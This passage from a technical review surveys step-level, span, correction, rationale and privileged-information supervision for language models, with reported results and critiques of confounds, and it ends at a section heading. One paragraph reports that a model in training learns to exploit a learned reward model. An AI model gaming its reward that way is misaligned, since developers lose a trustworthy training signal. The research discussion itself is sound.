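Human labels do much better when the task is to find the mistake. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, report scores on ProcessBench, a test in which a model must name the first wrong step or say that there is none. Its score, F1, balances performance on flawed and sound solutions. Two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model differed in their step labels:

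| Step labels | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Hardest problems (OmniMath) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Human step labels and labels estimated by sampling were close on easy problems but far apart on hard ones, where a model's success in completing a solution from a given step is a poor guide to whether that step is right. Sampling may therefore be enough for a developer who only wants more right answers. The case for paying people to judge the steps is stronger when the developer wants sound reasoning, especially on problems that current models rarely solve.

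### Step judgments from outcome training alone

In September 2026, Fan and colleagues showed that a model can learn to judge steps from outcome labels without sampling continuations. Their reward model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, then labels each step and gives a verdict on the final answer. It gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. The model writes several responses for each solution, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with a right verdict more likely, including their reasoning and step labels. The model should therefore learn to check carefully if doing so leads to better verdicts.

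Training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels raised the average ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, from 63.8 to 77.7. The score of a version that writes longer reasoning rose from 60.3 to 85.2, higher than the score of every other trained process reward model in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters. Two earlier methods for extracting step scores from outcome labels reached only 45.3 and 41.5 with the same Instruct model and 197,000 examples.

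Before any training on the 3,200 outcome labels, the small model already scored higher than the older model trained on PRM800K, which has 800,000 human step labels. Much of the small model's ability to check steps came from its earlier training, and the outcome labels mainly strengthened it. The comparison therefore does not show that 3,200 outcome labels are more useful than 800,000 human step labels.

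Better problem-solving doesn't explain the improvement. When Fan and colleagues instead trained the Instruct model to solve problems, with rewards for correct final answers, its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. Two annotators examined 60 solutions and found that the Instruct model trained to judge solutions had correctly located the first error in only 47, and had correctly explained it in only 38 of those.

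The paper supports the method with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning reveals about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

Z is the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and R the model's internal representation of the solution before it starts to reason. The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning gives about the step labels. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning. The second term increases with P_e, the model's error rate on outcomes, until P_e reaches 50%. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known. If the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, the error rate is 10% and the third term is 0.1 bits, the reasoning must carry at least 0.43 bits about the step labels.

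This guarantee is weaker than it may appear because the outcome is yes-or-no, so the bound can never exceed 1 bit, while specifying the location of the first mistake in a ten-step solution can take up to 3.5 bits. Reasoning that revealed only that some step was wrong, without revealing which one, could satisfy the bound. ProcessBench provides the evidence that the model learns where the mistake is.

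The formula is more useful for predicting when the method should fail. One case is a shortcut that gives away the outcome before any reasoning, and another is training that doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. The experiments demonstrated three other failures:

- **Steps loosely tied to the outcome.** In tasks that involve tools, an attempt can fail because the model never looked something up, with no step that is clearly wrong. Accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models.
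- **A weak starting model.** The older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its step judgments peaked early and then deteriorated. It may have learned to sense that a solution was wrong without finding out why.
- **No written reasoning.** When the model had to give its labels directly, training raised its ProcessBench score by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it reasoned first.

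The second failure is hard to notice because the outcome accuracy a developer would monitor still looks good. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping when that accuracy levels off and responses start getting shorter.

Getting much better at locating mistakes also did little to help the longer-reasoning model choose answers. The training raised its ProcessBench score by 25 points, but its accuracy when choosing among eight solutions to each problem rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. A perfect selector would have scored 78.1%, so the model was already within 5.3 points of the maximum before the training.

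### What developers of reasoning models chose

The Chinese company DeepSeek, some of whose researchers had worked on Math-Shepherd, decided against process rewards for its reasoning model R1. Its January 2025 report lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is hard to tell whether a step is right, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels don't scale. And a language model in training learns to exploit a learned reward model, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek found process reward models good at reranking finished answers, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the added computation. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, reported in the same month that its Kimi k1.5 model had done well without process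 reward models.

None of these reasons implies that step labels teach less per example. R1's training relied largely on problems whose answers a program could check, so even a high data ratio would have saved little human work. Persuasive steps can inflate the score from a learned reward model but not from such a program, although the program will still reward a correct answer reached by luck.

Proofs often have no final answer to check. In November 2025, DeepSeek described DeepSeekMath-V2, for which it trained a verifier to read a whole proof, identify its problems and score it, and then used that score as the reward. DeepSeek argued that right answers don't guarantee right reasoning, a gap Uesato and colleagues had measured three years earlier. Although the verifier examines the reasoning in detail, the model writing the proof receives only one score per proof.

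In September 2026, Fan and colleagues still described obtaining step labels as the main obstacle, because human labels are hard to scale and sampled labels take a lot of computation. Their method avoids most of that work when a strong model can check the steps and the steps determine the outcome. They tested it for finding mistakes and selecting answers, so it is not yet known whether its step judgments would improve a language model in training.

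## Experiments with spans and reasons in preference training

A program can check the answer to a math problem, but not whether a summary is good or a restaurant recommendation is sensible. Developers mostly train models for such tasks on preferences between whole outputs. Researchers have tried to get more information from each annotation by asking people to mark spans, correct mistakes or explain their choices.

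### Marked spans against ordinary comparisons

CH-Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They took pairs of replies that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Annotators chose the better reply in each pair, marked spans and gave reasons. The same model then rewrote the disliked spans in 277 replies one at a time, from left to right, producing 1,303 edits.

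The researchers then trained the model on pairs built from this data in several ways, and people compared the resulting models on 40 new questions. The table gives Elo scores, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. The intervals are for each model's difference from the top model.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
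| None | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites as demonstrations | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, subset | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

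The top model led the model trained on ordinary comparisons by 169 points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. But people made only 263 comparisons among the seven models, so the true win rate could be anywhere from 51% to 81%. In the GPT-4 judge's 2,898 comparisons, the lead was 253 points.

Marking spans took little extra time, probably because annotators had to read both replies carefully either way. Annotating a pair of replies in full took 455 seconds, 9% more than the 419 seconds for only choosing the better one. A footnote in the paper compares this 9% with a rise from 1612 to 1634, but the 1612 model also relied on marked spans. The extra time should instead be compared with the gain over the model trained on ordinary comparisons, which scored 1465.

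The top model differed from that baseline in several ways. The larger number of pairs contributed little, since training on 277 edits instead of 1,303 lowered the result by only 14 points. Isolating each change didn't clearly help either, since pairs of an original and its full rewrite, which differ in nearly five places on average, did about as well as the same number of single edits.

Which edits the model learns from seems to matter more. Training on first edits alone scored 95 points lower than training on the subset of edits drawn from the whole sequence. CH-Wang and colleagues take the subset's score as a sign that marking one span per reply could be enough. The score is weak evidence for this, because the later edits start from replies in which the model had already fixed other marked faults.

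The runs on edits also started from the model trained on the final rewrites, while the run on ordinary comparisons started from the original model. Training on the rewrites did not raise the score by itself, so the different starting point is probably not the main cause. The training loss differed too, because the researchers chose the loss that did best on validation data for each kind of pair. They used DPO for ordinary comparisons and APO-down, which suits pairs of very similar replies, for the edits. DPO sometimes failed catastrophically on stepwise edits.

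The biggest gap in the evidence is that the model never rewrote its replies without the spans, so some of the improvement may come from giving it a second attempt.

On 100 items that all the annotators labeled, their agreement on the better reply had a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on exact spans was negligible, but the method can work despite this because each mark only has to point to something worth fixing. The disagreement would probably be a bigger problem for a reward model that had to predict the marks.

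### Rewriting with and without a comment

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2023) includes the control missing from the span study. Crowd workers read summaries of Reddit posts, written by an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, and commented on the most important shortcoming of each. The model then rewrote each summary using either the comment or, as the control, only an instruction to improve it. People preferred the rewrite to the original 63.9% of the time with the comment and 59.4% of the time without it. The model therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement over 50% without a human comment.

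The comments had a greater effect on which faults the model fixed. Its rewrites addressed the annotator's main point 49.6% of the time with the comment and 30.8% without it. A comment can therefore help a model make the changes a particular person wanted, even if it adds little to average quality.

In an earlier paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the same group (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues) fine-tuned GPT-3 on summaries rewritten using only 100 comments. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unimproved summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

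The larger study did not reproduce this result. There, the model fine-tuned with 100 comments did worse than the instruction-tuned model that had written the original summaries. Scheurer and colleagues suspect the comments were the reason. They had written the first 100 themselves and often stated what the summary should include, while the comments from crowd workers were more varied.

With 5,000 comments, the fine-tuned model's summaries beat human summaries 31.3% of the time. The rate was 28.9% after fine-tuning on the same number of human-written summaries and 27.3% after fine-tuning on unimproved summaries. These figures are not comparable with the 51% in the earlier paper because the human summaries were much better this time.

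The crowd workers had also compared pairs of summaries. Using a reward model trained on those comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries worked better than every fine-tuned model at every dataset size. Part of the advantage came from the extra computation used to generate 64 candidates. Using the reward model to choose among summaries from the comment-trained model raised the win rate to 50.8%, so the comments and the comparisons seem to provide partly different information.

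### Corrected segments

Annotators can also correct mistakes instead of commenting on them. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this method to reduce hallucinations in image descriptions, such as mentions of objects that aren't in the picture. Annotators corrected replies to 1,400 prompts. The average reply had 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments.

Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected reply into three parts: the behavior people want, superficial features that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. Two separately written replies differ in all three ways, so a model needs many pairs to learn which differences matter. A corrected reply differs from the original almost only in the behavior people want, so they expect corrections to reduce the data needed and remove spurious cues.

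They also changed DPO to give corrected tokens more weight. Ordinary DPO scores a reply by adding the log probabilities of its tokens. Their version uses

score = (Σ log p over unchanged tokens + γ·Σ log p over corrected tokens) / (number unchanged + γ·number corrected)

with γ = 5. In a reply with 60 unchanged and 10 corrected tokens, this raises the corrected tokens' share of the weight from 14% to 45%.

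The table shows how often replies contained hallucinations on a test of 146 prompts. The model in the second row was trained on an existing set of questions and answers about images, but not on the corrections.

| Training | Any hallucination | False object |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.7% | 33.6% |
| Image questions only | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| Image questions and corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% |
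| Image questions and corrections, weighted DPO | 55.5% | 21.9% |

Half of the overall reduction came from the image questions. The corrections accounted for all of the reduction in false objects. Weighting the corrected tokens removed hallucinations from only about three more replies.

Yu and colleagues also trained the model on 2,200 whole-reply rankings from LLaVA-RLHF. About 200 corrections reduced hallucinations as much as those rankings did, so the rankings required about 11 times as many examples. Better-matched data may explain part of this difference, because the annotators had corrected the base model's own replies, while the rankings came from a different dataset. Testing this would require comparing rankings and corrections on the same replies.

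The evidence that corrections remove spurious cues is weaker than it looks. One such cue is a street, since models often report a person when an image shows one. Yu and colleagues measured how often models falsely reported common objects, both overall and in scenes where those objects usually appear. In those scenes, the rate was higher by an average of 1.7 percentage points for their corrected model and 9.2 points for LLaVA-1.5. But both rates rose by about 43% in relative terms, from 3.9% to 5.6% for the corrected model and from 21.8% to 31.0% for LLaVA-1.5. The corrected model hallucinated less everywhere, but relative to its overall error rate, its errors depended on the scene about as much as LLaVA-1.5's did.

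In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had another language model, Claude-2, correct the less preferred reply in each pair of an existing preference dataset with minimal edits. The edited and unedited versions formed a new pair, and the number of pairs stayed the same. The researchers then trained LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning and measured how often its replies beat those of a reference model.

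| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original pairs, one reward per reply | 46.5% |
| Edited pairs, one reward per reply | 51.2% |
| Edited pairs, one reward per token | 51.6% |

For token rewards, Xu and colleagues define a reply's score as the average of its tokens' rewards and fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If two replies have the same length and their unchanged tokens get the same rewards, those tokens cancel in the comparison, and training changes only the rewards of the edited tokens. This method cut reinforcement learning time from four hours to two but raised the win rate by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

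Nearly all of the 5.1-point gain therefore came from the edited pairs. Because Claude also judged the replies, some of the gain may reflect Claude's preferences. The result still agrees with those of Yu and CH-Wang and their colleagues, who found little or no benefit from emphasizing the changed tokens or splitting a rewrite into steps. An edited pair already shows the learner where the fault was, because the two replies are otherwise the same.

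### Separate rewards for separate faults

Wu and colleagues kept the marks and trained a separate reward model for each of their three types of fault. These models scored relevance for each part of a sentence, factual accuracy for each sentence, and completeness for the whole answer. The language model, T5-large, answered questions using supplied passages.

The reward models learned from feedback on 2,800 questions. For the baseline, the same group of workers compared four answers to each question, which gave six pairs. Marking the faults in one answer took about as long as making those comparisons, roughly 6 minutes per question.

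In a test on 200 questions, people judged the model with separate rewards better on 61, worse on 49 and equal on 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its advantage was clearer on missing information, with 39 wins and 19 losses. Annotators also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in its answers.

The baseline may have done poorly because overall preferences were hard to learn. Its reward model ranked 57.2% of new pairs correctly, compared with 70.9% for the reward model that ranked answers by missing information. Annotators also agreed more about specific faults than about which answer was better overall. Part of the benefit may therefore come from asking annotators a narrower question, which doesn't require them to mark any text.

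Using separate rewards lets developers choose the balance between them, but developers have to tune the weight of each one. The relevance reward favors short answers, and the completeness reward favors long ones. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer because the model copied large parts of the passages.

### Reasons attached to preferences

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a written reason to each preference pair. Language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters wrote all the reasons, and in most experiments the writer was the same model that the researchers then trained. It read both replies and the recorded preference, and explained why one reply was better. Training minimizes

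loss = DPO loss − γ·log P(reason | prompt, both replies, preference)

The second term trains the model to produce the reason, and γ sets the term's weight. After training, the model answers prompts without writing reasons.

Just and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on up to 12,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback. On Orca, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the fine-tuned starting model 60% of the time. DPO with reasons needed about 3,000, a data ratio of 3, and its win rate rose above 66% with more pairs. In a direct comparison, a model trained on 1,000 pairs with reasons beat one trained on 11,000 pairs without them, which would put the ratio above 11. On UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO got worse as the data increased, so a ratio would have little meaning.

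Length may explain part of these results. The judge, GPT-4o, was told to pick the reply that was "more helpful, harmless, and concise," and on Orca the DPO model's replies were more than five times as long as those of the model trained with reasons. Many of the reasons praised the preferred reply for being brief or direct. A model could learn to be brief from a few such reasons, and this judge would reward that brevity on almost every prompt. General reasons also worked with less data than detailed ones, as one would expect if a few broad lessons produced much of the gain. However, reasons also improved results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that includes a correction for length.

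The gain also depended on the model. For Zephyr-7B, detailed reasons gave a win rate of only 48% to 51% against ordinary DPO, while general reasons gave 55% to 58%.

Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons between examples to test whether their content mattered. The resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the correct reasons. A model trained on reasons with the opposite meaning won 10%. But the model trained on correct reasons beat ordinary DPO only about 60% of the time, so the wrong reasons must have damaged the other models. The tests therefore don't measure how much of the original gain came from the content of good reasons.

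The paper's theoretical argument concerns the generalization gap, the difference between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. With n examples, the bounds on this gap are proportional to

with reasons: √((I(θ; Z) + δ + η)/n)

without reasons: √((I(θ; Z) + I(θ; S | Z))/n)

Here Z is the preference, S is the prompt and both replies, θ is the trained model, and I measures shared information. The term I(θ; S | Z) is the information the model retains about particular prompts and replies beyond the preferences. Training with reasons replaces this term with δ + η. If I(θ; Z) is 100 bits, I(θ; S | Z) is 500 bits and δ + η is 100 bits, the total falls from 600 bits to 200, and the same guarantee takes a third as many examples.

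The conditions for the bound assume much of the conclusion. δ limits how much the model learns about the prompts and replies beyond the preferences and reasons, so a small δ assumes that reasons keep the model from absorbing irrelevant detail. η limits how uncertain the reason is once the preference is known, so a small η requires the preference alone to nearly determine the reason. This is true of "the first reply is better" but not of an explanation that discusses the replies. The theorem also describes a model that predicts preferences with the reasons as input, while the trained model writes replies without them.

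People supplied only the preferences, so anything else in the reasons had to come from information already in the model that wrote them. To the extent that the threefold saving is real, it suggests, like the machine-generated highlights for film reviews, that some useful detail doesn't have to come from annotators. It doesn't measure the value of human explanations.

### Correct chunks in translations

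The comparison with the fewest other changes comes from machine translation. Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted translation models to new kinds of text, using simulated users who highlight a correct part of each translation. The model learns to reproduce its own translation by maximizing

Σ wᵢ·log p(word i)

where wᵢ is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other. Sentence-level feedback uses the same translations and formula, but gives every word in a sentence the same weight. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human reference translations.

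| Feedback | German to English | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| Own translations, no feedback | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| Best sentence-level feedback | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Highlighted chunks | 32.3 | 38.8 |

For Spanish, training on the model's own translations without feedback gave nearly half the total gain. Sentence-level feedback added 0.6 points to that, while highlighted chunks added 3.2. Petrushkov and colleagues suggest that many phrases can be translated independently of their context, so a correct phrase is worth learning even from a bad sentence. Full reference translations added another 3.8 points.

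The researchers simulated the highlights by finding the longest run of words that each translation shared with a human reference. Real users would be less precise, so they also tested imperfect highlights. Leaving out half of the correct words lowered the score by 0.7 points for Spanish. Putting a quarter of the highlights on wrong words lowered it by 1.6, and putting half of them on wrong words removed the benefit entirely.

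Carton and colleagues found the opposite pattern in text classification, where missing highlights did more harm than extra ones. The difference probably comes from how each method uses the highlights. In translation, the model imitates the highlighted words, so it learns a mistake from a wrong highlight and nothing from a missing one.

### Dense rewards from ordinary preferences

A developer may be able to get rewards for individual words without collecting any finer labels. Theory already suggests that a learner can often recover step rewards from whole-output preferences, at some cost in data. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, describes a practical method called temporally coherent reward modeling. An ordinary reward model learns to score only finished replies, and its scores partway through are close to noise. Nikulkov adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry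 loss:

Σₖ (rₖ − r_final)² and Σₖ (rₖ − rₖ₊₁)²

where rₖ is the score after token k. Training changes only rₖ and treats the score it is compared with as fixed. Suppose replies with a certain opening end with a score of 2 half the time and 6 half the time. The first penalty is lowest if the opening gets a score of 4, the average. A mistake lowers the expected final score, so a sudden drop shows where it occurred. In one example, the score fell sharply when a list of Fibonacci numbers had 10 in place of 8.

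Nikulkov trained the reward models on a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. Given half of each reply, an ordinary reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better reply 51.1% of the time. With the penalties, this rose to 84.7%, and accuracy on full replies stayed the same. A larger model reached 88.9% at the halfway point.

A version trained on final answers to math problems scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step. A much larger model trained on step labels scored 78.3. Fan and colleagues later matched or exceeded that score using outcome labels and written reasoning, so the gap doesn't prove that human step labels are necessary.

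In reinforcement learning, the new reward model could also replace the value model, a separate network that predicts the final reward during training. This reduced peak memory use by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, without changing the quality of the language model's replies. There is no evidence yet that the method reduces the number of preferences needed.

The toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that rewarding a model after each sentence, instead of once at the end, can improve it even if no one collects finer labels. An existing classifier scored the toxicity of text from GPT-2, and the reward for each sentence was the text's score before the sentence was added minus its score afterward. Apart from a constant, these rewards add up to the baseline's single reward at the end, so the two versions differ only in when the model receives its reward. The average toxicity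 of the worst of four outputs fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards.

If a reward model can already score unfinished text, span labels may add little information about which parts of a reply are good or bad. They can still add information that the preferences don't contain. For example, if every preferred reply in the training data is both accurate and polite, marking a false sentence shows that accuracy matters.

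### Data ratios

Only Yu, Just and their colleagues report results from which a numerical data ratio can be calculated. Most of the others compared labels at equal dataset sizes, which shows at most whether the ratio is above or below 1.

| Study | Labels compared | Data ratio | Confounded by other changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 200 corrections, 2,200 rankings | About 11 | Yes: the rankings came from another dataset |
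| Just and colleagues, against the starting model | 3,000 pairs with reasons, 9,000 without | About 3 | Yes: the judge favored short replies |
| Just and colleagues, direct comparison | 1,000 pairs with reasons, 11,000 without | Above 11 | Yes: the judge favored short replies |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | 277 pairs of each kind | Above 1 | Yes: rewriting, starting model and training loss |
| Xu and colleagues | Equal numbers of edited and original pairs | Above 1 | Yes: Claude made the edits and judged the replies |
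| Wu and colleagues, question answering | Marks or comparisons on 2,800 questions | Unclear overall | Yes: separate rewards for each type of fault |
| Scheurer and colleagues | 5,000 comments, 5,000 comparisons | Below 1 | Yes: the comparisons selected from 64 summaries |
| Petrushkov and colleagues | Chunk or sentence feedback on the same translations | Above 1 | No, but the feedback was simulated |

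## Control tests of whether privileged information causes the gains

A method that uses extra information during training usually changes something else too, such as adding a term to the loss, a layer to the network or a second model to imitate. Any of these changes could improve the result by itself. A control test keeps the method and replaces only the information, and if the gain remains, the information did not cause it.

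Replacing the privileged information with random numbers or zeros removes all of that information, so any remaining gain comes from the method. Using information from another example instead removes only what is specific to the current example, and keeps the style, the length and whatever is true of the task in general.

Suppose accuracy is 70% with ordinary training, 76% when the method uses real comments, and 75% when zeros replace the comments. The method itself then accounts for five of the six points gained, and the content of the comments accounts for one. If comments from other examples give 72%, the four-point gap overstates the value of the real comments, because a comment that contradicts its example can do harm. Shuffled reasons did harm in preference training, so a test with mismatched information is most useful alongside a test with no information.

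### Poetic descriptions of digits

*A New Learning Paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) contains the first published experiments with SVM+, the classifier that uses comments to estimate how hard each example is. In one, the classifier had to tell handwritten fives from eights in 10 × 10 pixel images. An independent expert wrote a poetic description of each training image, and the researchers converted it into 21 numbers, such as the digit's aggressiveness from 0 to 2 and its tilt to the right from 0 to 3. SVM+ with these descriptions did better than an ordinary SVM, although the finished classifier took only pixels as input.

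In 2014, Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla tested whether privileged information causes SVM+'s gains by replacing it with randomly generated features. Provodin and colleagues report that they found identical results, but the one-sentence summary doesn't make clear what was being compared. If SVM+ did as well with random features as with real privileged information, the real information was useless. If SVM+ with random features only did as well as an ordinary SVM, the result is weak evidence about real privileged information, because SVM+ can learn to ignore noise.

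SVM+ reduces each digit's description to a weight on that training example, so Lapin and colleagues dropped the descriptions and chose weights that worked well on a large validation set. A weighted SVM using these weights outperformed SVM+. But the validation set supplied many extra labels, so this doesn't show that the descriptions are useless when only the training images are available.

### Generalized distillation

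SVM+ works for only one kind of classifier. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, proposed a method for any classifier, based on distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions. Their generalized distillation has two training stages:

1. Train a teacher model to predict the label y from the privileged information x*.
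2. Train a student model, which sees only the ordinary input x, on both the true labels and the teacher's predictions.

The student minimizes

(1/n)·Σᵢ [(1 − λ)·ℓ(yᵢ, σ(f(xᵢ))) + λ·ℓ(sᵢ, σ(f(xᵢ)))]

where f gives a score for each class, σ turns scores into probabilities, and ℓ is the usual classification loss. The soft label sᵢ = σ(teacher's scores/T) is the teacher's prediction for example i. A higher temperature T makes it less extreme. If the teacher scores two classes 2 and 0, the soft label is 88% and 12% at T = 1, but 62% and 38% at T = 4. The setting λ controls how much the student imitates the teacher, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

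Unlike a plain label, a soft label shows whether an example is clear or borderline. Lopez-Paz and colleagues therefore assume, without proving it, that the student learns from soft labels faster than the slow rate of 1/√n. Under this assumption, they show that the student has a better guarantee if the teacher's rule is also simple and accurate. They expect the largest benefit when data are scarce.

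### Ten times less data in an idealized task

Provodin and colleagues repeated the original experiments with more data and longer training. In one synthetic task, each input has 50 random features. A weighted sum of the features, plus random noise, determines the label, and the privileged information is the sum without the noise.

| Training examples | Ordinary training | Generalized distillation |
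|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 95% |
| 500 | 92% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 95% |

Distillation reached 95% with 200 examples, about a tenth of the roughly 2,000 that ordinary training needed. The teacher, which is given the sum itself, also scored 95%, so the student had little room to do better.

Provodin and colleagues point out that the advantage disappears as the data grow. Two learning curves with the same floor must eventually meet, so this is consistent with a saving in data. The bigger problem is that the sum gives each example's exact position relative to the boundary, which no annotator could supply. Another of the original tasks is closer to real annotation, because the privileged information is the three features that determine the label. With 200 examples, distillation raised accuracy on that task from 89% to 97%, and this advantage also faded with more data.

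A third result came instead from stopping training early. The teacher learned from 28 × 28 pixel images of digits, and the student from versions reduced to 7 × 7. Lopez-Paz and colleagues stopped training after 50 passes through the data. When Provodin and colleagues trained all the models for longer, the plain model caught up using the same images, so distillation had saved no data. It had probably saved no computation either, since the teacher had also trained for 50 passes.

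### Zeros in place of the information

Provodin and colleagues also tested TRAM, a method designed to reduce the harm from unreliable annotators. TRAM's network has a shared base and two output layers. TRAM first trains the base with an output layer that receives the privileged information, and then trains the other layer to work without it.

In the test, 30% of the labels were random, and the privileged information identified which ones. TRAM initially fitted the data better than an ordinary network. But it performed just as well with zeros in place of the privileged information, so the improvement came from the network's design. After enough training, the ordinary network matched it. All of these models learned the average of the good and bad labels, so TRAM had not removed the effect of the bad ones.

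The same paper compared the methods on four real datasets. The first two rows of the table show a ranking score that is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking, and the other rows show accuracy.

| Prediction | Ordinary training | Generalized distillation | TRAM | Teacher with the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a shopper will buy | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
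| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| Smoking or drinking | 69.1% | 69.1% | 66.5% | 73.1% |

The privileged information helped the teacher in every case, but neither method transferred the benefit to a model without that information. When the task was to predict shoppers' purchases, the information included clicks, which happen after the prediction is made. A click can make a purchase easy to predict without showing how to predict it from what the shop knew beforehand.

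Distillation from a teacher that sees privileged features can even do harm. Consider a linear model in which the privileged features affect the label but are independent of the ordinary features. With 10 features of each kind, 100 examples, and privileged features and noise contributing equal variance to the label, the formulas in Provodin and colleagues' appendix give an error in the student's weights of 0.225 (in units of the noise variance) with ordinary training and 0.239 with distillation. Distillation does worse because the teacher has more weights to estimate, and the student can't predict the part of the label that the privileged features explain.

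These tests are good evidence against using either method with plentiful data. They are weaker evidence about small datasets, because the researchers trained on 70% of each dataset, and the datasets had about 90,000 examples (asteroids), 260,000 (heart disease) and 900,000 (smoking).

### Distillation at every token

A language model's answer gives a teacher many more predictions to grade. In the on-policy distillation that Thinking Machines described in October 2025, the student writes an answer y to a prompt x, and training minimizes

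Σₜ [log S(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log T(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

averaged over answers the student writes. S and T are the probabilities that the student and the stronger teacher give to token yₜ after the same text. If the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 10%, the token adds ln 6 ≈ 1.8 to the loss, and training makes the student less likely to write it. Unlike a process reward model, the teacher needs no training on step labels.

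The method can need much less computation than training on outcome rewards. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that a model reached 70% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest after 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. In another comparison, Thinking Machines reported that the method used 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning. Like the company's comparison with worked examples, these figures measure computation, not human labels.

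### A copy that has read the solution

On-policy self-distillation removes the need for a stronger teacher. The teacher is a copy of the student that also sees some privileged information r, such as a worked solution. The student answers without it, and training minimizes

(1/L)·Σₜ D(T(· | x, r, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ S(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

where L is the length of the answer, and D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v)·log(P(v)/Q(v)) measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. Some versions swap the order of T and S.

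Suppose the student is answering the question about boiling water at high altitude. It has written that water there comes to a boil, and it gives the next word a 60% chance of being "later" and a 40% chance of being "sooner". A copy of the student that has read the correct answer gives "later" a 10% chance and "sooner" a 90% chance. The loss at this word is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ 0.55, and reducing it makes the student more likely to write "sooner".

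*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) combined this idea with outcome rewards. The method maximizes the expected reward minus β times the gap between student and teacher. The tasks, such as planning a trip with search tools or helping a customer of an online shop, took many turns. The teacher saw information from successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, but not that model's reasoning. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed.

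| Student and task | Outcome rewards | Imitating the larger model's actions, then outcome rewards | Self-distillation with outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, travel | 25.1% | 23.3% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, shop | 15.2% | 17.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, travel | 27.5% | 31.3% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, shop | 23.9% | 23.5% | 27.3% |

The middle column is a partial control, since those models also learned from the larger model's actions and still did worse. The paper did not include a control with information from the wrong task. The travel scores came from only 45 training tasks, so the result is promising where data are scarce. But the paper gives no data ratio, and a third model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gained only 0.7 points on travel tasks and lost 1.8 on shop tasks.

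### Solutions to the wrong problem

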